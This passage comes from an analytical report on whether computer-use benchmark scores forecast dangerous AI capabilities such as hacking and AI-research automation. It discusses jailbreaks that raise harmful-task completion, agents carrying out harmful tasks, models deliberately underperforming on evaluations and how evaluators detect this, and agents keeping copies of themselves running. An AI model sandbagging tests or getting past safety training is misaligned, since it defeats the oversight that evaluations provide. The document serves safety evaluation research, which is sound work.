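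Refusals can hide or exaggerate a link between computer-use skill and dangerous capabilities. Developers of the best models may also put the most effort into safety training, which would hide a real link, and the results for GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet fit this pattern. If training for computer use instead makes agents more likely to follow any instruction, the best computer users will complete harmful tasks most often, even if they are no better at the harmful part. The low refusal rate of UI-TARS-1.5 is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence because it comes from only one system.

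Refusal also depends on how a tester phrases the request. On the AgentHarm benchmark, GPT-4o completed 48% to 55% of harmful tasks when asked plainly and 73% when given a standard "jailbreak", a prompt that gets around safety training (cited in Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*).

Elicitation is uneven when one agent program suits some models better than others. In CUAHarm's graphical test, Claude 4 Sonnet completed none of the 30 tasks it did not refuse, although it had completed 28 of the 52 at the command line. It also scored zero on HackWorld. It most likely failed in CUAHarm because the program for controlling the screen suited it badly. The opposite bias arises if testers spend more time adapting their programs to the leading models, since the tests will then bring out more of those models' ability.

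Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHazard*, provide the clearest evidence of how much the program matters. Their benchmark has 2,653 tasks covering ten kinds of harm, including theft of data, sabotage and denial of service. Each task splits a harmful goal into steps that look like routine software maintenance, so the agent has to notice where the steps are leading. Feng and colleagues ran mostly open models inside three agent programs, and a language model judged from the full record of each run whether the agent had done harm. These are the rates for four of the models:

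| Model | Claude Code | OpenClaw | IFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 82.9% | 70.8% | 89.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 78.3% | 50.0% | 84.2% |
| Kimi-K2 | 24.6% | 71.1% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.4% | 24.1% | 80.5% |

Kimi-K2 looks far safer than Kimi-K2.5 in Claude Code but clearly more dangerous in OpenClaw. Across the six models that have results for both programs, the two rankings correlate at only 0.2. Comparing these scores with ordinary computer skill could therefore show a link with one program and none with the other. The scores also don't distinguish between a program making a model more able to do harmful tasks and making it more willing, because the program's instructions, tools and permissions could affect both.

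Deliberate underperformance is the hardest distortion to detect. It would probably hide a link between general skill and dangerous capabilities, because a model has to be fairly capable to recognise a test and fail it convincingly. It could also create a false link if some models held back on both the ordinary and the harmful test, because their low scores would make the results correlate even if the underlying abilities did not.

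Evaluators can partly check whether a model is pretending to fail at harmful tasks by comparing its performance on the ones it accepts with its performance on harmless versions. A model that pretended only on the harmful tasks would do worse on them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about equally well on both, so CUAHarm gives no sign that it was pretending. But a model that hid its ability on the harmless versions too would pass this check, so evaluators would need other evidence, such as METR's review of GPT-5's reasoning.

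The choice of benchmark can matter as much as the choice of program. Li and colleagues ranked 12 models on four agent-safety benchmarks, covering misuse, hidden malicious instructions and the pursuit of goals by unacceptable means. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement among the four rankings was 0.10. Random rankings would average 0.25, so there was no sign of agreement. Forecasters have no single "harmfulness" score to try to predict from computer skill.

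### Misuse outside tests

Reports of real misuse avoid some of the problems of benchmarks, because real attackers are willing to do harm and choose whichever model and program work for them. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises on defending against attacks that use AI agents. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and gained no ability from their tools that a typical attacker lacked.

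Many of the attackers combine cheap open models, or illegally resold access to commercial ones, with programs that security firms' testers had used to probe networks with permission. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that Infrawatch, a security company, found such programs running on 8,105 machines. They mostly look for basic mistakes, such as default passwords, leaked log-in details and badly configured services.

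Finding and using a leaked password is much closer to ordinary computer work than writing a new exploit. General computer-use scores should therefore best predict attacks of this kind, which do not need the strongest models. An evaluator who tracked only the leading models' scores on difficult exploits could miss the point at which cheap models became good enough to run simple attacks in bulk.

Computer-use skill did not necessarily cause the rise, though. Attackers may have become more active because a convenient program appeared, because access to models became cheaper or because they copied one another. The number of successful attacks depends on how many people try, how often they try and how often they succeed, and only the success rate directly reflects an agent's skill.

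Individual cases are hard to interpret too. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes JadePuffer, an attack in which an AI agent rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds and carried on. Long computer tasks require this kind of recovery from error. But although the agent could do damage, it might not have been able to collect a ransom. An analyst at the security company Expel pointed out that the ransom demand may have contained an invented bitcoin address and that the agent had not encrypted the victim's data in a recoverable way.

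Researchers told Axios that many early AI-assisted attacks contain basic mistakes, such as prompts left in the malicious code. These mistakes make it easier to tell that an attacker used AI. Investigators may miss more competent attacks or attribute them to people, so the known cases could understate what agents can do. Failed attempts that nobody noticed would have the opposite effect.

To use real attacks to test whether computer-use skill predicts dangerous capabilities, investigators would need to know which model ran each attack, how much a person helped, and how many similar attempts failed. They could then check whether models with higher computer-use scores succeeded more often against similar targets. The NCSC's reported findings do not include this information.

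## Past forecasts checked against results

Predicting agents' abilities before the results are known is a more demanding test of general measures. The fullest attempt is from February 2025, when Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research and the research programme MATS forecast how well agents would do by January 2026 on three benchmarks. These were SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), Cybench (40 hacking challenges from capture-the-flag competitions) and RE-Bench (AI research). The Cybench and RE-Bench forecasts concern dangerous capabilities.

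### From release date to general score to benchmark

Pimpale and colleagues predicted a general score from a model's release date, then a benchmark result from the general score. Their general score was the model's Elo rating on LMArena (then called Chatbot Arena), which rises when people vote for its answers. For the first step they fitted a straight line:

z = c × t + d

where t is the release date and z is the rating. For the second they used an S-shaped curve:

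y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × z + b)))

where y is the benchmark score, and a, b, c and d are constants that they estimated from the data. They fitted the line only to frontier models, those that scored at least as high as every earlier model. They fitted the curve to all models, because they expected the relation between general ability and benchmark score to be the same for weaker ones. This is the main attraction of working in two steps. Few frontier models had taken the agent tests, but nearly all of them had an Elo rating.

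To choose this method, the researchers tested six alternatives on past data. They started from either the release date or the computing power used in training, and went to the benchmark score directly, through Elo, or through the first principal component of other benchmark scores. The data came from 38 models on a public leaderboard. The researchers divided the models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the oldest group, predicted the next group, and repeated this with more and more of the data. These are the root mean square errors for frontier models, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses:

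| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through Elo | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

The principal component did best, but many frontier models lacked the scores needed to calculate it, so the researchers settled for Elo.

The backtest was much easier than the real forecast. Its six benchmarks tested skills such as mathematics, answering science questions and following instructions, and none included agent tasks. Some of its forecasts covered only two months. Good backtest results are therefore weak evidence that the method can forecast hacking scores almost a year ahead.

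For the agent forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench with one simple program, which gave each model a command line, Python and a file editor. METR supplied RE-Bench scores for eight models. A "low-elicitation" forecast used only the scores from the simple program, and a "high-elicitation" forecast added the best published scores. The published scores could be much higher. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple program and 62.2% with the best public one.

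### What agents had reached by January 2026

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025:

| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.13 |

The best published scores are comparable only with the high-elicitation forecasts, which were 6 points too high for SWE-bench and 16 points too low for Cybench. Nobody appears to have run the researchers' simple program on the models of late 2025, so the low-elicitation forecasts remain unchecked.

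RE-Bench scores are scaled so that the starting code gets 0 and the human experts' result gets 1. Agents ended the year above the experts, although the forecast had put them below. Differences in testing may explain some of the gap between the forecast and the result. METR had put little effort into elicitation for the scores behind the forecast, and the 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's result on only five of the seven tasks.

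The evidence for the Cybench miss is stronger. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reports the same 82% as Claude Opus 4.5's single-attempt score. Anthropic runs only 35 of the 40 challenges, but even if the model had failed the other five, it would have scored 72%. *Cybench*, a summary of Anthropic's later results, gives the same model 89%, which would make the miss larger.

The number of attempts matters more than the missing challenges. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the challenges when it had ten attempts at each. TakeOverBench, a site that tracks dangerous capabilities, lists the same model at 55%. A comparison that ignores the number of attempts could therefore make the high-elicitation forecast look 10 points too low or 11 points too high.

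Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when agents would reach certain scores. For 90% on Cybench with high elicitation, their best guess was December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved all 35 of the challenges that Anthropic runs. Solving one of the other five would have brought it to 90% on the full set, ten months before the best guess and two months before the interval began. They also expected agents to match the experts on RE-Bench around December 2026. Agents did so at least a year early, though the forecast's interval was nearly eight years wide and included the actual date.

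### Why the forecasts missed

The researchers had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out inference compute, the computing power a model uses while working on a task. Most of their data came from models that had improved through larger or better pretraining. OpenAI's o1 had just introduced a different approach, in which a model learns to reason at length before it answers.

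This omission is consistent with the misses on Cybench and RE-Bench, but not with the SWE-bench forecast, which was too high despite the same omission. One likely reason is that people had already worked hard on programs for SWE-bench, and the best of these used extra inference compute, so the high-elicitation data included some of the effect of that compute. Far fewer people had tried to improve models' performance on Cybench, which is why its two forecasts were so close together.

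The curve levels off at 100%, which may also have contributed to the SWE-bench error. According to Epoch AI, between 5% and 10% of the benchmark's problems are probably faulty. If the curve had levelled off at 93%, with the rest of the fit unchanged, the forecast would have been 81%. Epoch AI doubts that faulty problems are the full explanation, since the models it has tested have together solved 87% of the set.

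Elo ratings come from votes on chatbot answers, so they may barely reflect training that mainly makes a model a better agent, or deliberate work on cyber skills, such as Anthropic's for Sonnet 4.5. Cybench scores rose quickly, and so did scores on CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications. Peters notes that OpenAI's CVE-Bench scores doubled from 40% to 80% between August and November 2025.

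### AI Digest's survey of forecasters

People who made their own judgments also underestimated Cybench. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran a survey that asked about computer use, hacking and danger thresholds together. According to Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. They were mostly early in their careers and expected rapid progress in AI. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes:

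| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was too low on both OSWorld and Cybench, and further off on Cybench. Respondents could also give a range they were 80% sure contained the result. The result fell within 86% of these ranges for OSWorld and 70% for Cybench. Epoch AI read the reasons respondents gave and found that many had not extrapolated from the existing Cybench trend. Many also expected developers to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

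The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose by almost the same factor on both benchmarks, 8.2-fold on OSWorld and 8.5-fold on Cybench. Someone who knew the OSWorld result in advance and assumed the same growth in odds on Cybench would have predicted a Cybench score of 81%. This is the most direct sign that computer-use scores could have helped to forecast a dangerous capability, but it may well be luck. The odds rose only 3.5-fold on SWE-bench Verified and about 34-fold on FrontierMath, so the same assumption would have failed badly there. OSWorld's tasks also changed in July 2025, which makes its growth over the year uncertain.

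Epoch AI published no correlations between individuals' results on different questions, so it is unclear whether people who were right about one benchmark also did well on the others. Some evidence comes from three staff members of the AI Futures Project, which studies AI forecasts. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 and did particularly well on Cybench. One of them did worst on SWE-bench Verified and the other two did worst on RE-Bench, because they expected more progress than there was. The group's *AI 2027* scenario also overestimated progress. It forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

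These forecasters seem to have expected rapid progress on everything, which made their forecasts more accurate on Cybench but less accurate elsewhere. Their success on Cybench is therefore poor evidence that they understood how hacking relates to other skills.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels during 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that cybersecurity would go from low to medium, and a 65% chance for model autonomy. Both happened. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the median chance of a rise from medium to high was only 30%, but that happened too. (OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, from its framework.)

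Epoch AI suggests that cybersecurity and autonomy were easier to predict because they are closely tied to coding and computer use, where people already expected large gains. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to devise new weapons threats, but gave too little weight to the other way of reaching the threshold, which was to give meaningful help to people with only basic training. Three yes-or-no outcomes cannot show much about forecasting skill, and each depended on OpenAI's judgment as well as on what its models could do. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if computer skills predict hacking ability better than ability in biology.

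### AISI's changing doubling time

Forecasters can also ignore general measures and extend a trend in the dangerous capability itself. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* does this with a time horizon for hacking. In AISI's self-contained tasks, an agent must find and exploit a weakness, for example by breaking into a website or working out what a compiled program does. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and had experts estimate times for the rest. It calculated each model's horizon at an 80% success rate, instead of METR's usual 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes.

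In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. If a horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every D months, then after m months it is

H = H₀ × 2^(m / D)

Going from 16 minutes to 8 hours takes about 4.9 doublings, or 39 months at the first rate and 23 months at the second. A revision made after only three months therefore moved the forecast date well over a year earlier.

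Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then rose far above both trends. Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Just over six months of growth would have raised that to about 28 minutes at the slower rate or 40 at the faster one. In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of 8 hours or more on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. AISI could not say whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and it had too few long tasks to measure the two models' horizons precisely.

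AISI had checked whether the 4.7-month figure depended on any one model. When it left out each model in turn, the figure stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check measured how well the trend fitted past models, and it did not show that the next two would depart from the trend.

Doubling times also depend on choices unrelated to how fast models improve, such as the starting date. A Lyptus Research study, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, found a doubling time of 9.8 months from 2019 onwards and 5.7 months from 2024.

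Another factor is the amount of text an agent may process in each attempt. AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens to keep models comparable. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens in a later analysis, *More compute, more capability*, the trend over the past year became about 60% steeper. That would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months. The estimated horizon of the best models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, because newer models make better use of a large budget and long tasks are the first to reach the limit. Pimpale and colleagues also left out this factor, so extending a trend in hacking scores does not avoid the problem.

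AISI has also misjudged how hard its own tests would be. It spent five months building Zero Energy, the simulated company network that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that the models solved it the first time AISI used it, and that the speed of progress surprised the institute. This result calls for some caution because, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had no human defenders and a faulty router setting gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

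### Were general measures better than past cyber scores?

Pimpale and colleagues' backtest compared two ways of forecasting a model's benchmark score from its release date. Forecasting the model's Elo rating first, and then the score from that rating, gave an error of 9.5 points, compared with 12.5 points for forecasting the score directly. The backtest covered only ordinary benchmarks, and no published study has compared the two approaches on the same dangerous capability.

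Cybench scores available in early 2025 allow a rough comparison between a forecast from the benchmark's own trend and one from the general measure. Princeton HAL's *Cybench Leaderboard* lists 20% for a September 2024 version of o1-preview and 25% for a January 2025 version of o3-mini. If the odds of success had kept growing at that rate, the score at the start of 2026 would have been 43%. The forecast from the general measure was 55% or 66%, depending on elicitation, and the best actual score was 82%. But the two early scores differ by only two challenges out of 40. If o3-mini had solved one more, the trend forecast would have been 55%, and if it had solved one fewer, 31%. With so few past results, a general measure helps mainly by making a forecast less sensitive to luck on a few tasks.

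Extending an early cyber time horizon trend also gave a forecast that was too low. In mid-2025, Peters (2025), *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, estimated that the best models had a 50% chance of completing hacking tasks that take people 6 minutes, and that this length was doubling every 5 months. That implies about 18 minutes by February 2026. Lyptus Research estimated roughly three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. Much of this tenfold gap could come from differences in measurement, because Peters relied heavily on AI to estimate how long the tasks take people, while Lyptus Research worked with ten security professionals.

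A general measure might have predicted the next hacking results better than AISI's own trend, depending on which estimate a forecaster used. AISI calculates from METR's data that time horizons on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. In November 2025, that rate would have given a better forecast than AISI's own doubling time of 8 months. But AISI calculated it using later data. The doubling time METR had published earlier in 2025 was about 7 months, which would have been little improvement. METR's tasks also include some cybersecurity, so its trend is not fully independent of hacking ability.

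These comparisons used chatbot ratings and software tasks as their general measures. Pimpale and colleagues mention OSWorld only as an agent benchmark they did not cover. No published forecast appears to have used computer-use scores to predict a dangerous capability.

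## What a timeline forecast would need

No published forecast turns computer-use scores into a date for a dangerous capability. A forecaster who wanted to make one would have to argue from the score to an agent's general ability, then to its score on a dangerous-capability test, then to the harm it could do outside the test, and finally to a date. Each step needs its own evidence:

| Step | What has to be true | Evidence needed |
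|---|---|---|
| Computer-use score to general ability | The score depends more on planning and persistence than on clicking or familiarity with the test | Agreement with other long tasks, among models of the same age |
| General ability to dangerous-capability score | Models at the same general level do about equally well on the dangerous test | Results on both tests for many models, including specialised ones |
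| Dangerous-capability score to real harm | Agents that pass the test can also succeed against defenders and practical obstacles | Trials with live defenders or human beginners, and records of real attacks |
| Real harm to a date | Progress towards a known threshold continues at a known rate | Earlier forecasts that came true |

Each step loses information. If each quantity depends only on the one before it, the correlation between the first and the last is the product of the correlations at each step. For example, if computer-use scores correlate with general ability at 0.9, general ability with hacking scores at 0.85, and hacking scores with success against real networks at 0.7, then computer-use scores correlate with real success at about 0.54 and account for about 29% of the variation in it.

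The step from test scores to real harm has the least evidence. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as in finding vulnerabilities. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating adversaries. An attacker needs these skills against a defended network, but few benchmarks test them.

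*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a way to estimate this step for people who use AI to do harm. Trials with human participants take months, so it would use the trials of older models to predict the results for new ones:

U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Here U is how much a model adds to what people can do, the Bs are its scores on public benchmarks, and the βs are weights that researchers estimate from past trials. Each danger would have its own benchmarks. Biology might use graduate-level exams and a test of following instructions, while hacking might use coding and exploit-writing tests. Neither example includes a desktop test. Estimating five weights takes results from far more than five models, but most trials have covered only one or a few.

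### What would make the forecast credible

The fitted relation has to predict the scores of models left out of the fit more accurately than release date and training compute alone do.

The relation must also hold across developers and training methods. A forecaster can check this by leaving out all of one developer's models, or all the models that reason at length before answering, and predicting their scores from the rest. The spread of these reasoning models may have contributed to the error in Pimpale and colleagues' Cybench forecast.

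Elicitation has to be comparable on both tests. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that evaluators need to read the run logs as well as the scores, because a score alone does not show whether an agent exploited the grader or a token limit stopped it early. Both tests also need tasks that the best models still fail.

A forecast also needs a threshold score for serious harm and a reason for choosing it. Extending a general trend does not supply that threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for example, projects that the best models will reach about 4.4 units on its original scale by October 2028, rising by 0.55 units a year, but the scale does not show at what score a model could take over a company's network.

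Finally, forecasters have to publish their predictions before the results are known. Otherwise, they can choose whichever method happens to fit the results. In 2025, Epoch AI wrote that it expected OSWorld scores to pass 85% by the end of the year, but the best score was 72.6%. A METR employee published forecasts for 2026 in January and within weeks thought the software ones were much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). These errors went in opposite directions, and we know about them only because the forecasts were public. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that even good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about more distant ones.

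### A study that would meet these requirements

A suitable study could start with hacking, where good tests already exist. Researchers would collect about 40 models from at least eight developers, including small models trained for graphical interfaces and models with extra security training. Each model would do a set of long office tasks, with both a screen and a command line available. It would then try to take over simulated company networks with its safeguards off. Every model would have the same token budget for these attacks and get partial credit for each stage it completed.

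Some of the networks would have human defenders. Before testing, a panel of security professionals would set the threshold. For example, an agent might have to take over half the defended networks for less than the cost of hiring a skilled attacker. This would tie the threshold to a change in what attackers could afford, though professionals might disagree about where to set it.

The researchers would fit two forecasts to the 25 oldest models. The baseline would use release date, training compute and a general score. The other would add the computer-use score:

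log-odds of success = a + b × date + c × log(compute) + d × general score + e × computer-use score

Researchers would publish two predictions for each of the 15 newest models, one using the computer-use score and one without it, before testing the model on the networks. If the score added nothing, each forecast would be closer about half the time. The forecast using the score would need to be closer for at least 12 of the 15 models, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The researchers would also check whether that forecast consistently underestimated any one developer's models.

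Running the office tasks on 40 models would cost about $320,000, based on the price of running OSWorld 2.0 with Claude Opus 4.8. Tests on the defended networks would probably cost far more. Waiting for 15 new models could take a year, and by then the best might already have passed the threshold. Testing existing models in order of release would be faster but a weaker test, because the researchers would already know roughly how good those models were. The result would apply only to hacking, and biology would need a separate study with human participants.

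### How errors turn into dates

Suppose a forecaster expresses the threshold as a time horizon. If a model's horizon is now H and doubles every D months, it reaches a threshold T after

months = D × log₂(T / H)

If H or T is wrong by a factor of *k*, the forecast date moves by D × log₂(k) months. A large error in the horizon therefore produces a moderate error in the date, but that error can still be as long as the warning the forecast was supposed to give.

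One such error comes from timing the people whose speed sets the standard. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. The required success rate has a larger effect. When the best model had a horizon of about an hour at 50% success, Epoch AI estimated that its horizon at 99% would be roughly a hundredth as long, though METR's data are too thin to measure such high reliability well. Naam compares benchmarks with real work and finds that the 80% horizons people extrapolate from general scores are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. METR found a gap of similar size between software and graphical computer use.

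| Source of error | Factor | Doublings | Delay at 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of human testers | 2.3 | 1.2 | 5 months |
| Benchmark tasks instead of OpenAI's real work | 33 | 5.0 | 20 months |
| Benchmark tasks instead of Google's real work | 41 | 5.4 | 21 months |
| Software instead of graphical tasks | 50 | 5.6 | 23 months |
| 50% success instead of 99% | 100 | 6.6 | 27 months |

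These delays should not simply be added together, because the errors overlap. Real work is partly harder because it demands more reliability, for instance.

Sampling error can matter as much as the choice of task. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for one of METR's estimates. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or about 15 months at the same rate.

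An error in the doubling time has a different effect, which grows with the distance to the threshold. AISI's two estimates of the doubling time for hacking were 4.7 months and 8 months. Three doublings would take 14 months at the faster rate and 24 at the slower one, while ten would take 47 or 80.

The rate might also change. Suppose the next doubling takes 4 months. If every later one takes the same time, ten doublings take 40 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, they take 26 months, and if each takes 10% more, they take 64. At first, a forecaster with a few noisy data points could hardly tell these cases apart. Zvi makes a similar point about current forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time*, saying that small changes in acceleration can make dramatic differences in when things happen.

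### METR's current trend

Kinniment and colleagues reported on 20 November 2026 that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, these models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

The update also added more open-ended tasks that depend on judgment, and the models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These abilities are harder to measure because no script can check the answers and experts have to spend time on each one.

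Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but cautioned that the acceleration might not extend to tasks that are hard to verify. Most computer-use benchmarks and many hacking tests are checked automatically, so scores on both may rise together, and faster than the judgment and stealth that a long attack requires.

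It is also unclear how long the current rate will last. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of an earlier update, put growth at about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold (doubling every 7.6 months) before 2024. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending and could no longer grow so fast. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. Going from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours would take about 9 months at the faster rate and 20 at the slower one.

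### How the AI Futures Project arrives at its dates

The AI Futures Project's timeline models, the most detailed public ones, forecast when AI research will be automated. The original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) it would take to build an Automated Coder. A company with an Automated Coder would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

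*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) describes this method as serviceable but acknowledges huge weaknesses. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree strongly about whether each doubling should become easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the parameter for this can move the model's forecast for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The full model has 33 parameters, and METR's simpler alternative has 8.

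Lifland and his co-authors therefore added two other starting points, AI companies' revenue and "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up software engineers. They extrapolate uplift minus one, so that having no effect counts as zero. If engineers now worked 1.5 times as fast, three doublings would take them to 5 times as fast, because 0.5 would become 4. Starting from uplift avoids converting a benchmark score into an effect on research, but the uplift figures often come from engineers' self-reports.

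The project changed its forecast sharply in November, after METR's investigation at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's estimates that AI was making progress there 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their methods give these dates:

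| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's "research taste" (judgment about which research to pursue) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can automate | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point of Epoch AI's general score | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

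Of the existing forecasts, the one based on uplift per point of general score comes closest to linking a general score to a dangerous ability. With its other assumptions unchanged, it gives July if AI had no meaningful effect on research a year ago, and December if staff reports of that effect were accurate. It also assumes that each additional point will keep adding more uplift than the one before.

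The February date needs particular caution. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the model put the probability of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. Keeping only the runs that match that speed-up means relying on parameter values the forecasters had considered unlikely. They call their attempt to explain the model's error highly preliminary. When they also required runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the projected date became later.

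Most of these dates depend partly on METR's estimate, and outsiders cannot check the evidence for it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence. METR would not have been surprised if total progress was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Zvi thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is a realistic possibility, but less than 50% likely.

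The project's forecasts have also moved in both directions. In late 2025, its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which treats such revisions as healthy. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November he expected the more advanced Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. These forecasts are for different milestones, but shifts of a year or more within months suggest the uncertainty is at least that large.

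### The dispute over extrapolating benchmarks

Some critics object that a benchmark trend depends on the choice of task. Epoch AI argues that a similar analysis of chess programs would have given AI a time horizon of hours or days in the early 1990s, when AI could do almost nothing else. Marcus adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar. METR itself expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

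A more basic objection is that the scores may not measure amounts. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks can usually rank models but may not show how much better one is than another, so they cannot tell us how fast AI is improving. This can also be a problem for time horizons, although they are measured in hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying human time by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty for AI. In METR's data, difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A doubling time estimated from models whose horizons were passing through that range would be too short for later models. Outside that range, however, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time,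 which supports METR's method for today's models.

The trend has held up in some other checks. METR tried straight-line and hyperbolic curves on models released up to March 2025, and an exponential curve fitted much better. Witkin objected that METR timed a small, biased sample of its peers. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, uncertainty about the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons themselves were less reliable. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR used more skilled people for its harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

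Naam's objection is about real work, and he argues that the gap is widening. He estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and agents at Google only on tasks of about 9 minutes. He also estimates that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations predicted. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%.

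Fitting a logistic curve to OpenAI's two figures for each month suggests how both can be true. On these curves, the horizon at 50% success rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months, while the horizon at 80% rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Each curve is very rough because it rests on two points, and researchers may have given agents different work as the agents improved. Still, agents seem to have become much better at sometimes completing long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. The 50% horizon is more relevant to attacks that can be retried, and the 80% horizon to an agent that must reliably keep copies of itself running against opposition.

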